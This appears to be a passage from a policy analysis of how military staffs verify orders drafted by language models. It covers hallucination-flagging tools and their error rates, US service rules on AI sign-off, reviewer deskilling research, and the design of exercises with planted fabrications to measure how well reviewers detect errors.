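Suppose a draft order contains 200 claims, of which 4 are false, and a tool flags 80 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones. On average it raises

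4 × 0.80 + 196 × 0.10 = 3.2 + 19.6 = 22.8 flags

About 3 of the 23 flags, or one in seven, are correct. Of the 177 unflagged claims, 0.8 are false on average.

Staff may tolerate checking seven flags to find one false claim, but they could still be tempted to raise the threshold. With the same d′ of about 2.1, a tool that flags only 2 percent of true claims would raise about 4 false flags instead of 20, but it would catch only 53 percent of the false claims. The tradeoff is worse for software that works fragment by fragment. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) set several detectors to raise one false alarm per 100 correct fragments, which would mean about 40 false alarms in a 3,000-word order. At that setting, every detector missed more than two-thirds of the places where a hallucination began.

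Checking 23 flagged claims at 2.5 minutes each takes 57 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for all 200 claims. The reviewer will then be tempted to stop, which may be a mistake, depending on how well they would have read the remaining claims. The table assumes that an unaided reader catches 60 percent of false claims and that a source check exposes a false claim 90 percent of the time.

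| What the reviewer does | False claims found | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything without the tool | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Checks the flags and reads the rest as carefully | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Checks the flags only | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Checks the flags only, when the tool catches 45% of false claims | 1.6 | 2.4 |

With a good tool, a reviewer who ignores the unflagged text still does better than one who reads everything unaided. The last row shows what could happen if the model repeats two of the four errors every time. A sampling tool might flag those two no more often than it flags true claims. Its detection rate would then be 45 percent, and the order would go out with more errors than if the staff had never used the tool. Nobody would notice, because the number of flags would hardly change.

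The second row is probably too optimistic as well. Fewer than one in 200 of the unflagged claims is false, compared with one in 50 before, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. The errors the software fails to flag may also be the ones that look most natural to a person.

Very different outcomes can also produce the same average of 0.8. If the tool's misses are independent, about 59 percent of such orders keep at least one false claim. But errors in a text often come in groups. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested models on questions about collections of documents, found that Gemini's answers with any hallucination contained four on average, while ChatGPT's contained 1.5. If all four errors in an order follow from one invented bridge, the tool might catch all of them in four orders out of five and none in the fifth.

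The reviewer can use the earlier rule, p × L > c, to decide which unflagged claims to check. Before the tool runs, each claim has a 2 percent chance of being false, so a 2.5-minute check is worthwhile if the loss from an error would exceed about two hours. For a flagged claim, the chance is 14 percent and the threshold falls to 18 minutes. For an unflagged claim, the chance is about 0.45 percent and the threshold rises to about nine hours. The reviewer can reasonably skip most unflagged claims but should still look up the few that, if false, could cause friendly fire or send a battalion to the wrong crossing. For any kind of error that the tool can't detect, the absence of a flag doesn't lower the chance of error, so the two-hour threshold still applies.

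## Sign-off rules and what they require in practice

Software can flag doubtful claims, but a person still has to approve the order. This sign-off is a recorded approval in which a named person accepts responsibility for the document. The commander then knows who is responsible for an error, but not whether that person opened every source or read only the first page.

A review is nominal if its sign-off leaves no evidence that anyone checked any claim. Even a careful review is nominal if the reviewer records none of the checks. A rule allows nominal review if an officer can appear to comply without opening a source. Most of the published American rules on generative AI allow it.

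### What the services ask of users

The U.S. Army's main rule, *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (June 2024), warns about hallucinations and states that users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use." Users are not "inherently responsible" for what a model produces, but they are responsible for the products and decisions they make with its help. If a model invents a phase line, an officer is therefore at fault only if they accept it into an order. The memo stays in effect until the Army replaces or withdraws it, and no replacement is known.

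The *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the same sentence about verification. The Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message from January, made GenAI.mil the service's standard platform. Users must verify the platform's output before official use and are accountable for the result. The message replaced one from October 2024 but left the longer guidance in place.

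The Navy's first rule was more specific about what to check. According to Federal News Network, a September 2023 memo told users to proofread and fact-check, check the credibility of sources and deal with inaccuracies, and it held each organization's leaders accountable for unintended consequences. The Marine Corps guidance lists this memo as superseded, although the January 2026 message still cites it. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later Navy memo, mainly about which tool to use, that ordered every command to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026.

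The Army and Marine Corps rules put the duty to verify on the user, meaning the person who typed the request. At Fort Polk, the drafts went on to section chiefs, and an order also goes through the executive officer and the commander. The rules don't specify what these later readers should check again. They could easily assume that the user had verified everything, much as the partners at the Illinois law firm left the citations to whoever had used ChatGPT.

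The rules also don't set aside any time for checking or give the reviewer access to sources. Looking up every claim in a 200-claim order would take more than eight of the roughly ten hours the Fort Polk staff had left after its first draft. An officer who can't do everything the rule requires has to decide privately what to skip, then sign as though the check were complete.

Both services want users to label any document that a model wrote in whole or in part. With a label, the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship would have known that a chatbot had helped to write it. But readers can't tell from a label whether anyone checked the text.

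### What stays on record

The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires the owners of an AI system to keep prompts and output, including each round of changes, as official records. The public can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act.

The records can show a check only if it led to a correction. If the model's draft has a battalion crossing phase line Copper and the signed order has it crossing Amber, somebody changed the name. In an order with 200 claims, 10 of them false, a reviewer who looked up every claim and caught nine errors would leave nine edits and no trace of the other 191 checks. If investigators found no edits, they could not tell whether the draft had been perfect or nobody had read it.

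The strictest published rule applies only to public affairs, the staff who write press releases and deal with journalists. Under the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an office that wants to publish machine-written material first has to plan who will review it. The instruction suggests three checks:

- that the text credits each statement to the right person or organization
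- that the sources are generally considered authoritative
- that newer sources have not shown the information to be wrong or out of date

Staff may not release output they can't verify. They must tell readers when AI created content central to the product, and the file's metadata must record that someone reviewed it.

The record of a review can be a stock sentence. The department's sample notice for readers states that staff reviewed and edited the content "to verify appropriateness and compliance with DoD policies and guidance." That wording doesn't show whether the reviewer checked any sources. Press officers must at least record that a review took place, but the instruction doesn't extend to operations orders, in which an error could get people killed.

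| Rule | Who is responsible | What to check | Disclosure of AI use | Record of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, September 2023 (superseded) | Leaders of the organization | Facts and credibility of sources | Not reported | Not reported |
| U.S. Army, June 2024 | The user | All outputs | Users should label documents | None |
| U.S. Marine Corps, December 2024 | The user | All outputs | Users are responsible for labels | None |
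| Department of Defense, July 2025, public affairs only | Reviewers set out in a plan | Whether the text is fit for release | Required if AI content is central | A statement that staff reviewed it |
| U.S. Army, August 2025, records | Owners of the system | Nothing about accuracy | On request, under the Freedom of Information Act | Prompts and outputs, but not checks |
| U.S. Marine Corps, January 2026 | The user | Any output for official use | None | None |

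The Pentagon's general rules may be stricter, but they aren't public. The public affairs instruction cites a July 2024 memo of guidelines and guardrails for generative AI, which the department gives only to authorized personnel who ask in writing. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announced a public set of assessments based on that memo, but these are for people who lead AI projects, not for officers who review drafts.

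ODNI's *ICD 203* makes intelligence analysts responsible for excellence, integrity and rigor in their thinking and work practices. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official summary, the Director of National Intelligence last approved these standards in June 2023. The law behind them requires finished intelligence to be timely, objective and based on all available sources. A reader will find it hard to judge from a finished paragraph how rigorous the analyst was. The endnotes that ODNI requires under Directive 206 let a later reader check the sources. But a model can write endnotes too, so their presence is not evidence that anyone has checked.

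### The case for broad rules

Broad wording is useful because the same Army memo covers award citations, supply summaries and operations orders. A single checklist would either waste hours on award citations or be dangerously lax for operations orders.

Models also change faster than regulations. The Army reviews its memo once a year, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for new frontier models within 30 days of release, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. A central list of typical errors could be out of date within months.

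Another argument is that if the Pentagon prescribed ten checks, an officer who had done all ten could blame the checklist for an error that none of them covered. When the rule is simply to verify the output, the commander, who knows the mission, has to decide how to do that and take responsibility for the decision.

These are good reasons to let commanders choose the checks, but the checks can still be recorded. The Army could keep its one-sentence rule and add that the signer should list the claims they looked up, with the source and the version of the draft. At ten seconds an entry, listing the 20 most consequential claims would take less than four minutes. A tired officer could still make up entries, but a colleague could test any of them by opening the source. An officer might also be more reluctant to write a false entry than to skip a check.

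The Navy's incentives may make careful checking less likely. SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy* describes a spring 2026 memo that encourages staff to record how much time AI saves them and announces a challenge for people with "the greatest measurable time savings." The article mentions no matching measure of accuracy. A sailor who skips the source checks can report a larger saving than one who does them.

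### Who could tighten the rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions as of February. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April.

A working council on the same subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the division had been too busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, to organize meetings. The council has resumed but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Officials also said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

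GAO also surveyed ten officials, each from a different AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The survey is weak evidence about how officers review drafts, because the department has more than 300 AI projects and the ten surveyed include tools that identify targets.

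Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the principles come from a memo, not a department instruction. Project teams understand that the principles are important, but they are not rules.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published its report. Even a fully staffed office of ten could not inspect how more than 1.6 million users check their drafts, so stricter practice will probably have to come from the services or from individual units. The White House has not assigned the job to another office. Kane and Chaudhry write that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, which includes the reliability of AI systems, one of its four pillars but did not say which office should provide it.

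On 21 September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote to the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. They asked for inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and failures inside government departments, to have unrestricted access to examine two reported failures: the false report on the Chinese ship, and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

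The senators also wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors." No review process can guarantee that. The demand has the same weakness as the Army's rule, because it requires a result without specifying a check or a record of whether anyone did the check.

An investigation could be more useful. In the lawyer cases, judges found out who had checked what by questioning the people involved, and an inspector general could do the same for the ship report. But if the reviewers left no record, investigators would have to rely on what people remembered or would admit months later.

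No inspector general appears to have responded publicly. The DoD Office of Inspector General did report that the department had not clearly defined the role of its main AI office, but that was before both the letter and the ship report.

### Three reviewers in a row

Several people usually read a brigade order before the commander signs it, which looks like strong protection. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60 percent of the false claims, and a miss by one makes a miss by the next no more likely. The share that all three miss is

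0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4 percent. If the order contains ten errors, the first reviewer finds six on average, the second finds 2.4 more, and the third finds about one, although all three may spend the same time reading.

Most of this gain disappears if the reviewers rely on the same cues, such as whether a phase line's name sounds right. If all three miss exactly the same claims, the miss rate stays at 40 percent.

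A real staff probably falls in between. Suppose each reviewer catches 95 percent of the easy errors and 25 percent of the hard ones, and half the errors are of each kind. Each reviewer still catches 60 percent on average. Together, the three would miss almost none of the easy errors but 42 percent of the hard ones, or about 21 percent overall. That is more than three times the 6.4 percent given by simple multiplication.

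People may also read less carefully when they know that others will read the same text. If this lowers each reviewer's detection rate from 60 to 30 percent, the three together miss 34 percent of errors, even if their misses are unrelated. At 26 percent each, the three reviewers who initialed the order would miss about 40 percent, no better than one attentive reviewer working alone.

There is little evidence on which case is most realistic. Wolfe and colleagues found that having two people search together for rare targets did not raise the detection rate, but staff officers usually read separately and at different times. There is no known study of successive reviewers checking machine-written orders.

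Giving each reviewer a different check may help more than adding another reviewer. Suppose that, of ten errors, four require a comparison with the division's order, three require specialist knowledge and three show up as contradictions within the draft. If three reviewers each take one kind and catch 90 percent of it, they miss one error in ten. But if the reviewer comparing the draft with the division's order is called away, all four of those errors may go uncaught.

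### Named validators

The Fort Polk captains propose a similar division of work. In their Modern War Institute article, they call for named validators for each class of product, a version-control process and a single authoritative source for the plan. They also want units to write limits on AI into their standard procedures before an operation tests them. For example, a model should not write the commander's intent unless a person explicitly validates the text. They argue that a brigade that adopts AI without validators, version control and a single source is worse off than one that does not adopt it. This claim goes further than their evidence, since they did not compare brigades with and without these measures.

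Naming a validator should reduce the risk that each reader assumes somebody else has checked. If the fires chief validates the fires matrix, the executive officer knows whom to ask. Version control would address the problem in the Louisiana case, where a lawyer had a model rewrite a brief after a clerk had checked it. Each validation would apply to one numbered version, and any later change would need a new validation.

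Naming a validator does not ensure that anyone checks the output, however. The Illinois law firm had in effect named one, the partner who used ChatGPT, and her colleagues did not notice that she had not looked up the cases. The captains do not specify what a validator must open or write down, so their proposal still allows a validator to sign off with little or no checking. A brigade could fix this by having each validator attach a list of the claims checked and the sources opened.

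Some errors also spread across product classes. The same phase line may appear in the order, the timeline, the matrix and the map overlay. If four validators each check only their own product for internal consistency, the brigade could still publish two names for one line. It might do better to make one officer responsible for control measures across all products and another for times and distances.

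Each validator would also need a deputy, because planning continues through the night and the fires chief has to sleep. The deputy would need to know enough about fires to recognize a bad matrix, and a junior officer who has only edited a model's drafts may lack that knowledge.

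## Whether staff who learn on machine drafts can still check them

A junior officer who calculates march times by hand learns how slowly a bridging column moves at night, because a senior officer corrects the figure or the column arrives late. Years later, that officer can quickly spot a march time that is too short, an error that checking the sources or reading the draft closely would not reveal. If a model writes the movement tables, the next junior officer may handle more of them but will have fewer chances to get a march time wrong and learn from it.

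Experienced officers who stop drafting may lose a skill that new officers who never draft may not acquire at all. The loss might show within months and might be reversed with practice, but a failure to learn could go unnoticed until the experienced officers have moved on. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use at work mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are developing any. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

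A survey of software developers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), gives the mechanism some support. Developers reported that when they programmed with AI, they searched and read documentation less and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. However, they found and fixed bugs about as often as before, and all of these results are self-reported.

### Losing a skill

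The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The clinics used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

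Nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma, so these figures don't measure how often the doctors found one when it was there. If 40 percent of patients had one in both periods, the doctors found an adenoma in 71 percent of the affected patients before and 56 percent after.

The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion* lists seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

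A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before that period, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent after it. These differences could easily be due to chance.

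Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, and most of the Polish decline may have been in polyps that small. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring, but doctors can improve over three years for many reasons.

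A headquarters would be more like the Polish clinics, because officers would use a model on most days and occasionally work without one. Both trials measured detection, which makes them more relevant to review than a test of writing would be. But the doctors were looking for growths without AI, and neither trial measured how well people find an AI's own mistakes, which is the reviewer's task.

### Never acquiring it

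Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more directly in a trial for the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, about 15 percent of the marks, although the paper gives 17 percent. That group was also not reliably faster at the tasks.

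The quiz's debugging questions asked people to find and diagnose faults in code, and the gap between the groups was widest on those questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. They suggest, plausibly, that the gap arose because developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone.

Among the developers with the assistant, scores depended heavily on how they used it.

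| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Took the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

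The people who left checking and repairs to the assistant learned least, and the same could happen to a staff that hands those jobs to software. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so weaker programmers may have relied on the assistant more.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. Pupils who practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those with only books and notes. They then scored 17 percent lower than that group in the exam, but did not think they had learned less.

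The exam measured how well pupils solved problems, not whether they could detect errors, but the practice scores offer some indirect evidence about detection. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the chatbot answered the practice problems correctly 51 percent of the time. Its statistical model implies that pupils with the chatbot scored about 36 points out of 100 higher than the others on problems the chatbot always got right, and about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Many pupils evidently accepted wrong answers to problems that some of them could have solved alone.

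Losses may also take longer to develop than most experiments last. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. The loss on entrance exams took about two years to reach full size, 18 percent for college entrance and 24 percent for high school. Pupils chose when to start, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment. These exams also measured performance rather than error detection.

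While officers have the tool, their work may not show whether they are learning. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Among the agent users, novices produced programs as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood their own code less well. A commander who judged junior officers by their machine-assisted orders might likewise be unable to tell which of them could check such an order.

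### Do experts catch more?

Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced. The physician who missed the invented splint in Seoul was the least experienced there.

But years in a job don't reliably predict detection skill. Before their training session, the intelligence analysts were no better than the public at spotting machine-made images. In every phase of the Norwegian trial, the seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in a larger share of patients than the experienced doctors did. Before AI, the shares were 31.9 percent and 28.3 percent. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced doctors may have overestimated polyp size or looked more carefully. The inexperienced doctors spent a median of ten minutes on the inspection, compared with nine for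 the experienced doctors, and the two groups also saw somewhat different patients.

There is less evidence about deadlines. In the pathology experiment, where half the images had a ten-second limit, people with more professional experience relied less on the AI's estimates. No known study has compared how well experts and novices find fabrications in text under a deadline, though one may exist. An expert's advantage could grow when time is short, because an engineer who remembers how fast a bridging column moves can reject a wrong march time in seconds, while a novice needs minutes to look up the speed. But an expert who trusts a quick impression could miss an invented control measure that a slower novice would have checked.

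### Reasons to expect less harm

People can also learn from language models. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, mathematics scores rose by 17 percent with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85 percent with no help. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment at Harvard in which physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no reliable difference in learning outcomes between short and long periods of AI use, so losses may not always grow with time as they did in China.

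Most of these results concern AI used for teaching, but an officer who asks for a finished annex at hour 12 is not trying to learn how to write one.

Language models could also give junior officers more practice. Weist, the staff college instructor, suggests in Small Wars Journal that a battalion staff could rehearse in garrison with a model playing its higher headquarters, without waiting for a real one to be available. He also warns that officers who accept the model's products uncritically could lose the repeated deliberation that builds judgement. More rehearsals would probably help if the officers still did the planning themselves. In Turkey, the pupils who used the plain chatbot did better during practice but learned less.

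A third argument is that people have given up skills to machines before without much harm. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed accountants from calculation to work on tax strategy. Accountants can safely get worse at addition because the software almost never adds wrongly. Pilots, however, have to take over when an autopilot fails, and Bastani and colleagues note that American regulators advised them to use autopilot as little as possible for that reason.

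The disagreement therefore depends on whether someone still has to catch the tool's mistakes. A staff could safely forget how to format a matrix, but someone must know how long a march takes as long as models get march times wrong. Losing one skill affects only some of the errors, but the damage is not small. In the invented order with ten errors, three needed specialist knowledge, and reviewers who caught 90 percent of each kind missed one error on average. If their successors caught only 45 percent of the specialist errors and still caught 90 percent of the rest, they would miss about 2.4.

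### Keeping the skill

Junior officers could draft by hand first, then compare their version with the model's. The luggage-screening experiments suggest that advice does less harm when it follows a person's own assessment. The Chinese data also fit this, since AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users had only small losses. No known experiment tests hand drafting among staff officers. Hand drafting takes time, so a unit might limit it to one section of each training order, such as the movement table for an engineer.

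Officers probably won't choose to draft without a language model unless prompted. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though they may already have been weaker solvers. The effect of cost on requests suggests that a small obstacle, such as making officers write an outline before the tool opens, would reduce how often they use it.

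Exercises without the tool would give officers practice and show commanders who can work unaided. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that the researchers associate with AI was linked to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The researchers think contests without AI select people who use AI to supplement their own practice rather than replace it. If so, exercises without the tool may be better at identifying good reviewers than at training them.

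A ban also needs enforcement. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent did in a second pilot with stricter instructions. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to confirm that people complied. Officers under orders have more reason to obey than online workers do, but a unit would do better to switch the tool off for the exercise than to rely on an instruction.

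Schools could also use a model that gives hints instead of answers. Bastani and colleagues tested this with another group of pupils. Their practice scores rose by 127 percent, and their exam scores were about the same as those of pupils without AI, so the hints prevented the loss in exam scores but did not improve learning. Teachers had to give the model correct solutions and lists of common mistakes for every problem. A staff college could do this for a planning exercise, but a brigade could not do it for a real operation.

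The military evidence does not show whether any of this works over a career. The Fort Polk account covers one rotation, and the staff college exercise lasted two weeks. Neither source reports how the officers performed months later. It is uncertain whether any armed force has run a longer study. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, so nobody could yet have followed its users for two years, which is how long the entrance exam losses in China took to develop.

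## Measuring detection with planted fabrications

The accounts from Fort Polk, the staff college and the courts do not include how many errors the reviewers missed, but an exercise can measure this. Its organizers put a known set of false claims, called planted fabrications or plants, into a draft and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers mark 12 of 20 plants as false, their detection rate for plants is 60 percent. Whether they would catch the same share of a model's own errors depends on how closely the plants resemble those errors.

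### Building the test

Suppose a brigade is training on a fictional campaign, and its staff reviews orders drafted by a language model, each containing about 200 claims. A small control team that takes no part in the reviews runs the test.

The team first collects errors that the brigade's own model makes by having it draft orders from old exercise material and checking every claim with no time limit. The team then adapts these errors to the new scenario, changing one detail at a time. The kinds of error that the Fort Polk captains listed would be a sensible start.

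| Kind of error | True version | Planted version | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 2nd Battalion holds the bridge | 3rd Battalion holds the bridge | The division's order |
| Inverted phase lines | Cross Amber, then Copper | Cross Copper, then Amber | The timeline in the same draft |
| Invented control measure | Report at Checkpoint 7 | Report at Checkpoint 12 | The division's list, which ends at 9 |
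| Wrong march time | 3 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | Knowing how fast the vehicles move at night |

A second officer confirms that each planted claim is false and that the reviewers could discover this. Otherwise the team might blame a reviewer for accepting a true claim.

Counting false alarms fairly requires true claims that are as hard to judge as the planted false ones. The easiest way to get them is to write two versions of each order, with half the chosen claims false in version A and the other half false in version B. Half the reviewers read each version, so every claim that is false for one group appears in its true form, in the same place, for the other. If many reviewers reject a claim even when it is true, they are reacting to how odd it looks.

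The team records every planted fabrication in a register, with its exact wording, its place in the draft, the correct wording and the source that proves the correct wording. Reviewers must not see the register, but the exercise director should be able to open it at any time.

Each reviewer then gets one hour to check one order and three hours to check another. The team randomly assigns the time limits to the orders, and half the reviewers start with the one-hour limit. In the experiment with alien prescriptions, people who had worked with a timer seemed to keep hurrying after it was gone, so the team should also compare the reviewers' first reviews separately.

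The system logs which sources each reviewer opens and when. If a reviewer accepted the invented checkpoint without opening the division's order, more time or a link to the right page might have helped. If she had the list of checkpoints open for two minutes, she may need practice in comparing texts line by line. She may also have had the list open without reading it, so the team should ask her afterwards.

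Some of the claims that reviewers mark will be the model's own errors. These are neither plants nor false alarms, so the team has to look up every marked claim before deciding how to count it.

False alarms also help to explain why detection differs between tempos. Suppose reviewers with three hours catch 60 percent of the plants and reject 10 percent of the true claims, while reviewers with one hour catch 40 percent and reject 4 percent. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5 in both cases, so the commander could simply ask the hurried reviewers to query more. If the hurried reviewers instead catch 40 percent but still reject 10 percent of the true claims, d′ falls to about 1.0, and asking for more queries would mostly produce more false alarms.

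Before any document leaves the exercise, the team removes every planted fabrication. It restores the correct wording from the register, then searches the timelines, matrices and map overlays that the staff made from the draft, because a false phase line may have spread to all of them. It also deletes the drafts from any library that the model searches, since a plant left there could appear in a real order months later. A second person should repeat the search.

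### How much 20 plants can show

With 20 plants, luck has a large effect on the score. Statisticians express this with an interval, a range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of plants found, n is the number of plants, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 12 out of 20, the interval runs from about 39 to 78 percent, so the staff might miss anywhere from about 22 to 61 percent of such errors. If reviewers found 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50 to 69 percent.

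Comparing two tempos takes more plants, because luck affects both scores. If reviewers find 12 of 20 with three hours and 8 of 20 with one hour, haste seems to have cost them 20 percentage points, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

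plants at each tempo, where p₁ and p₂ are the two true detection rates.

| Detection rate with more time | Detection rate with less time | Plants needed at each tempo |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 95% | 85% | 138 |

The last row uses the approximate detection rates from the simulated luggage-screening experiment on time pressure. An exercise that could show a drop from 60 to 40 percent would probably miss a drop from 60 to 50 percent, even though one more of every ten errors would reach the battalions.

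The team can write fewer than 95 different plants, since a plant that ten officers read counts ten times. If 19 officers each review one order with five plants at each tempo, the test produces 95 results per tempo and takes 76 working hours. The formula assumes independent results, which isn't quite true because a careless officer will miss several plants and a difficult plant will fool several officers. Using the same officers at both tempos removes part of this problem, but 95 is still better treated as a minimum.

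### Estimating the errors nobody found

Plants can also help to estimate how many real errors remain in an order. Programmers call this error seeding, and Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s. Someone adds known bugs to a program before others inspect or test it. If they find 60 percent of the added bugs, they have probably found about 60 percent of the original ones too, so

estimated real errors = real errors found / detection rate for plants

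If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted fabrications and also 6 real errors, the estimate is 6/0.6 = 10 real errors, of which 4 are still in the order. This estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reviewers catch only 40 percent of the real errors, there were 15, and 9 remain.

The estimate is also imprecise. Using the two ends of the Wilson interval instead of 60 percent gives about 2 to 10 remaining errors. Even that range is too narrow, because finding six real errors was also partly luck.

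Pooling different kinds of error can bias the estimate. Suppose the reviewers found 9 of 10 planted contradictions but only 3 of 10 invented control measures, again 12 of 20 in total. If the six real errors they found were three of each kind, the estimated totals for the two kinds are 3/0.9 = 3.3 and 3/0.3 = 10. The order then had about 13 real errors rather than 10, and about 7 remain undetected. A team can make this correction if it records the kind of each planted error, although each estimate then rests on only ten plants.

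Two reviewers who read the same order separately can produce a similar estimate without planted errors. Suppose one finds six real errors and the other finds five, with three in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so the second probably found about half of all the errors, which again gives a total of ten. But the estimate will be too low if both miss a wrong name because it looks ordinary. This method would suit a real operation, where planting errors would be reckless.

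### False weapons in real luggage

Airports plant false targets during everyday work using threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the weapon was false, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener misses the false weapon, the system displays a message saying so. The false weapon therefore disappears within moments, whereas a false phase line planted in an order stays there until someone removes it.

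In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. The average pass rate in the covert tests was 79 percent, compared with an estimated 85 percent for a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the projected images. This is good evidence that plants can measure a real skill, at least for X-ray images.

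A few plants say little about an individual, however. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences rather than luck. They found that it followed a standard formula:

new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

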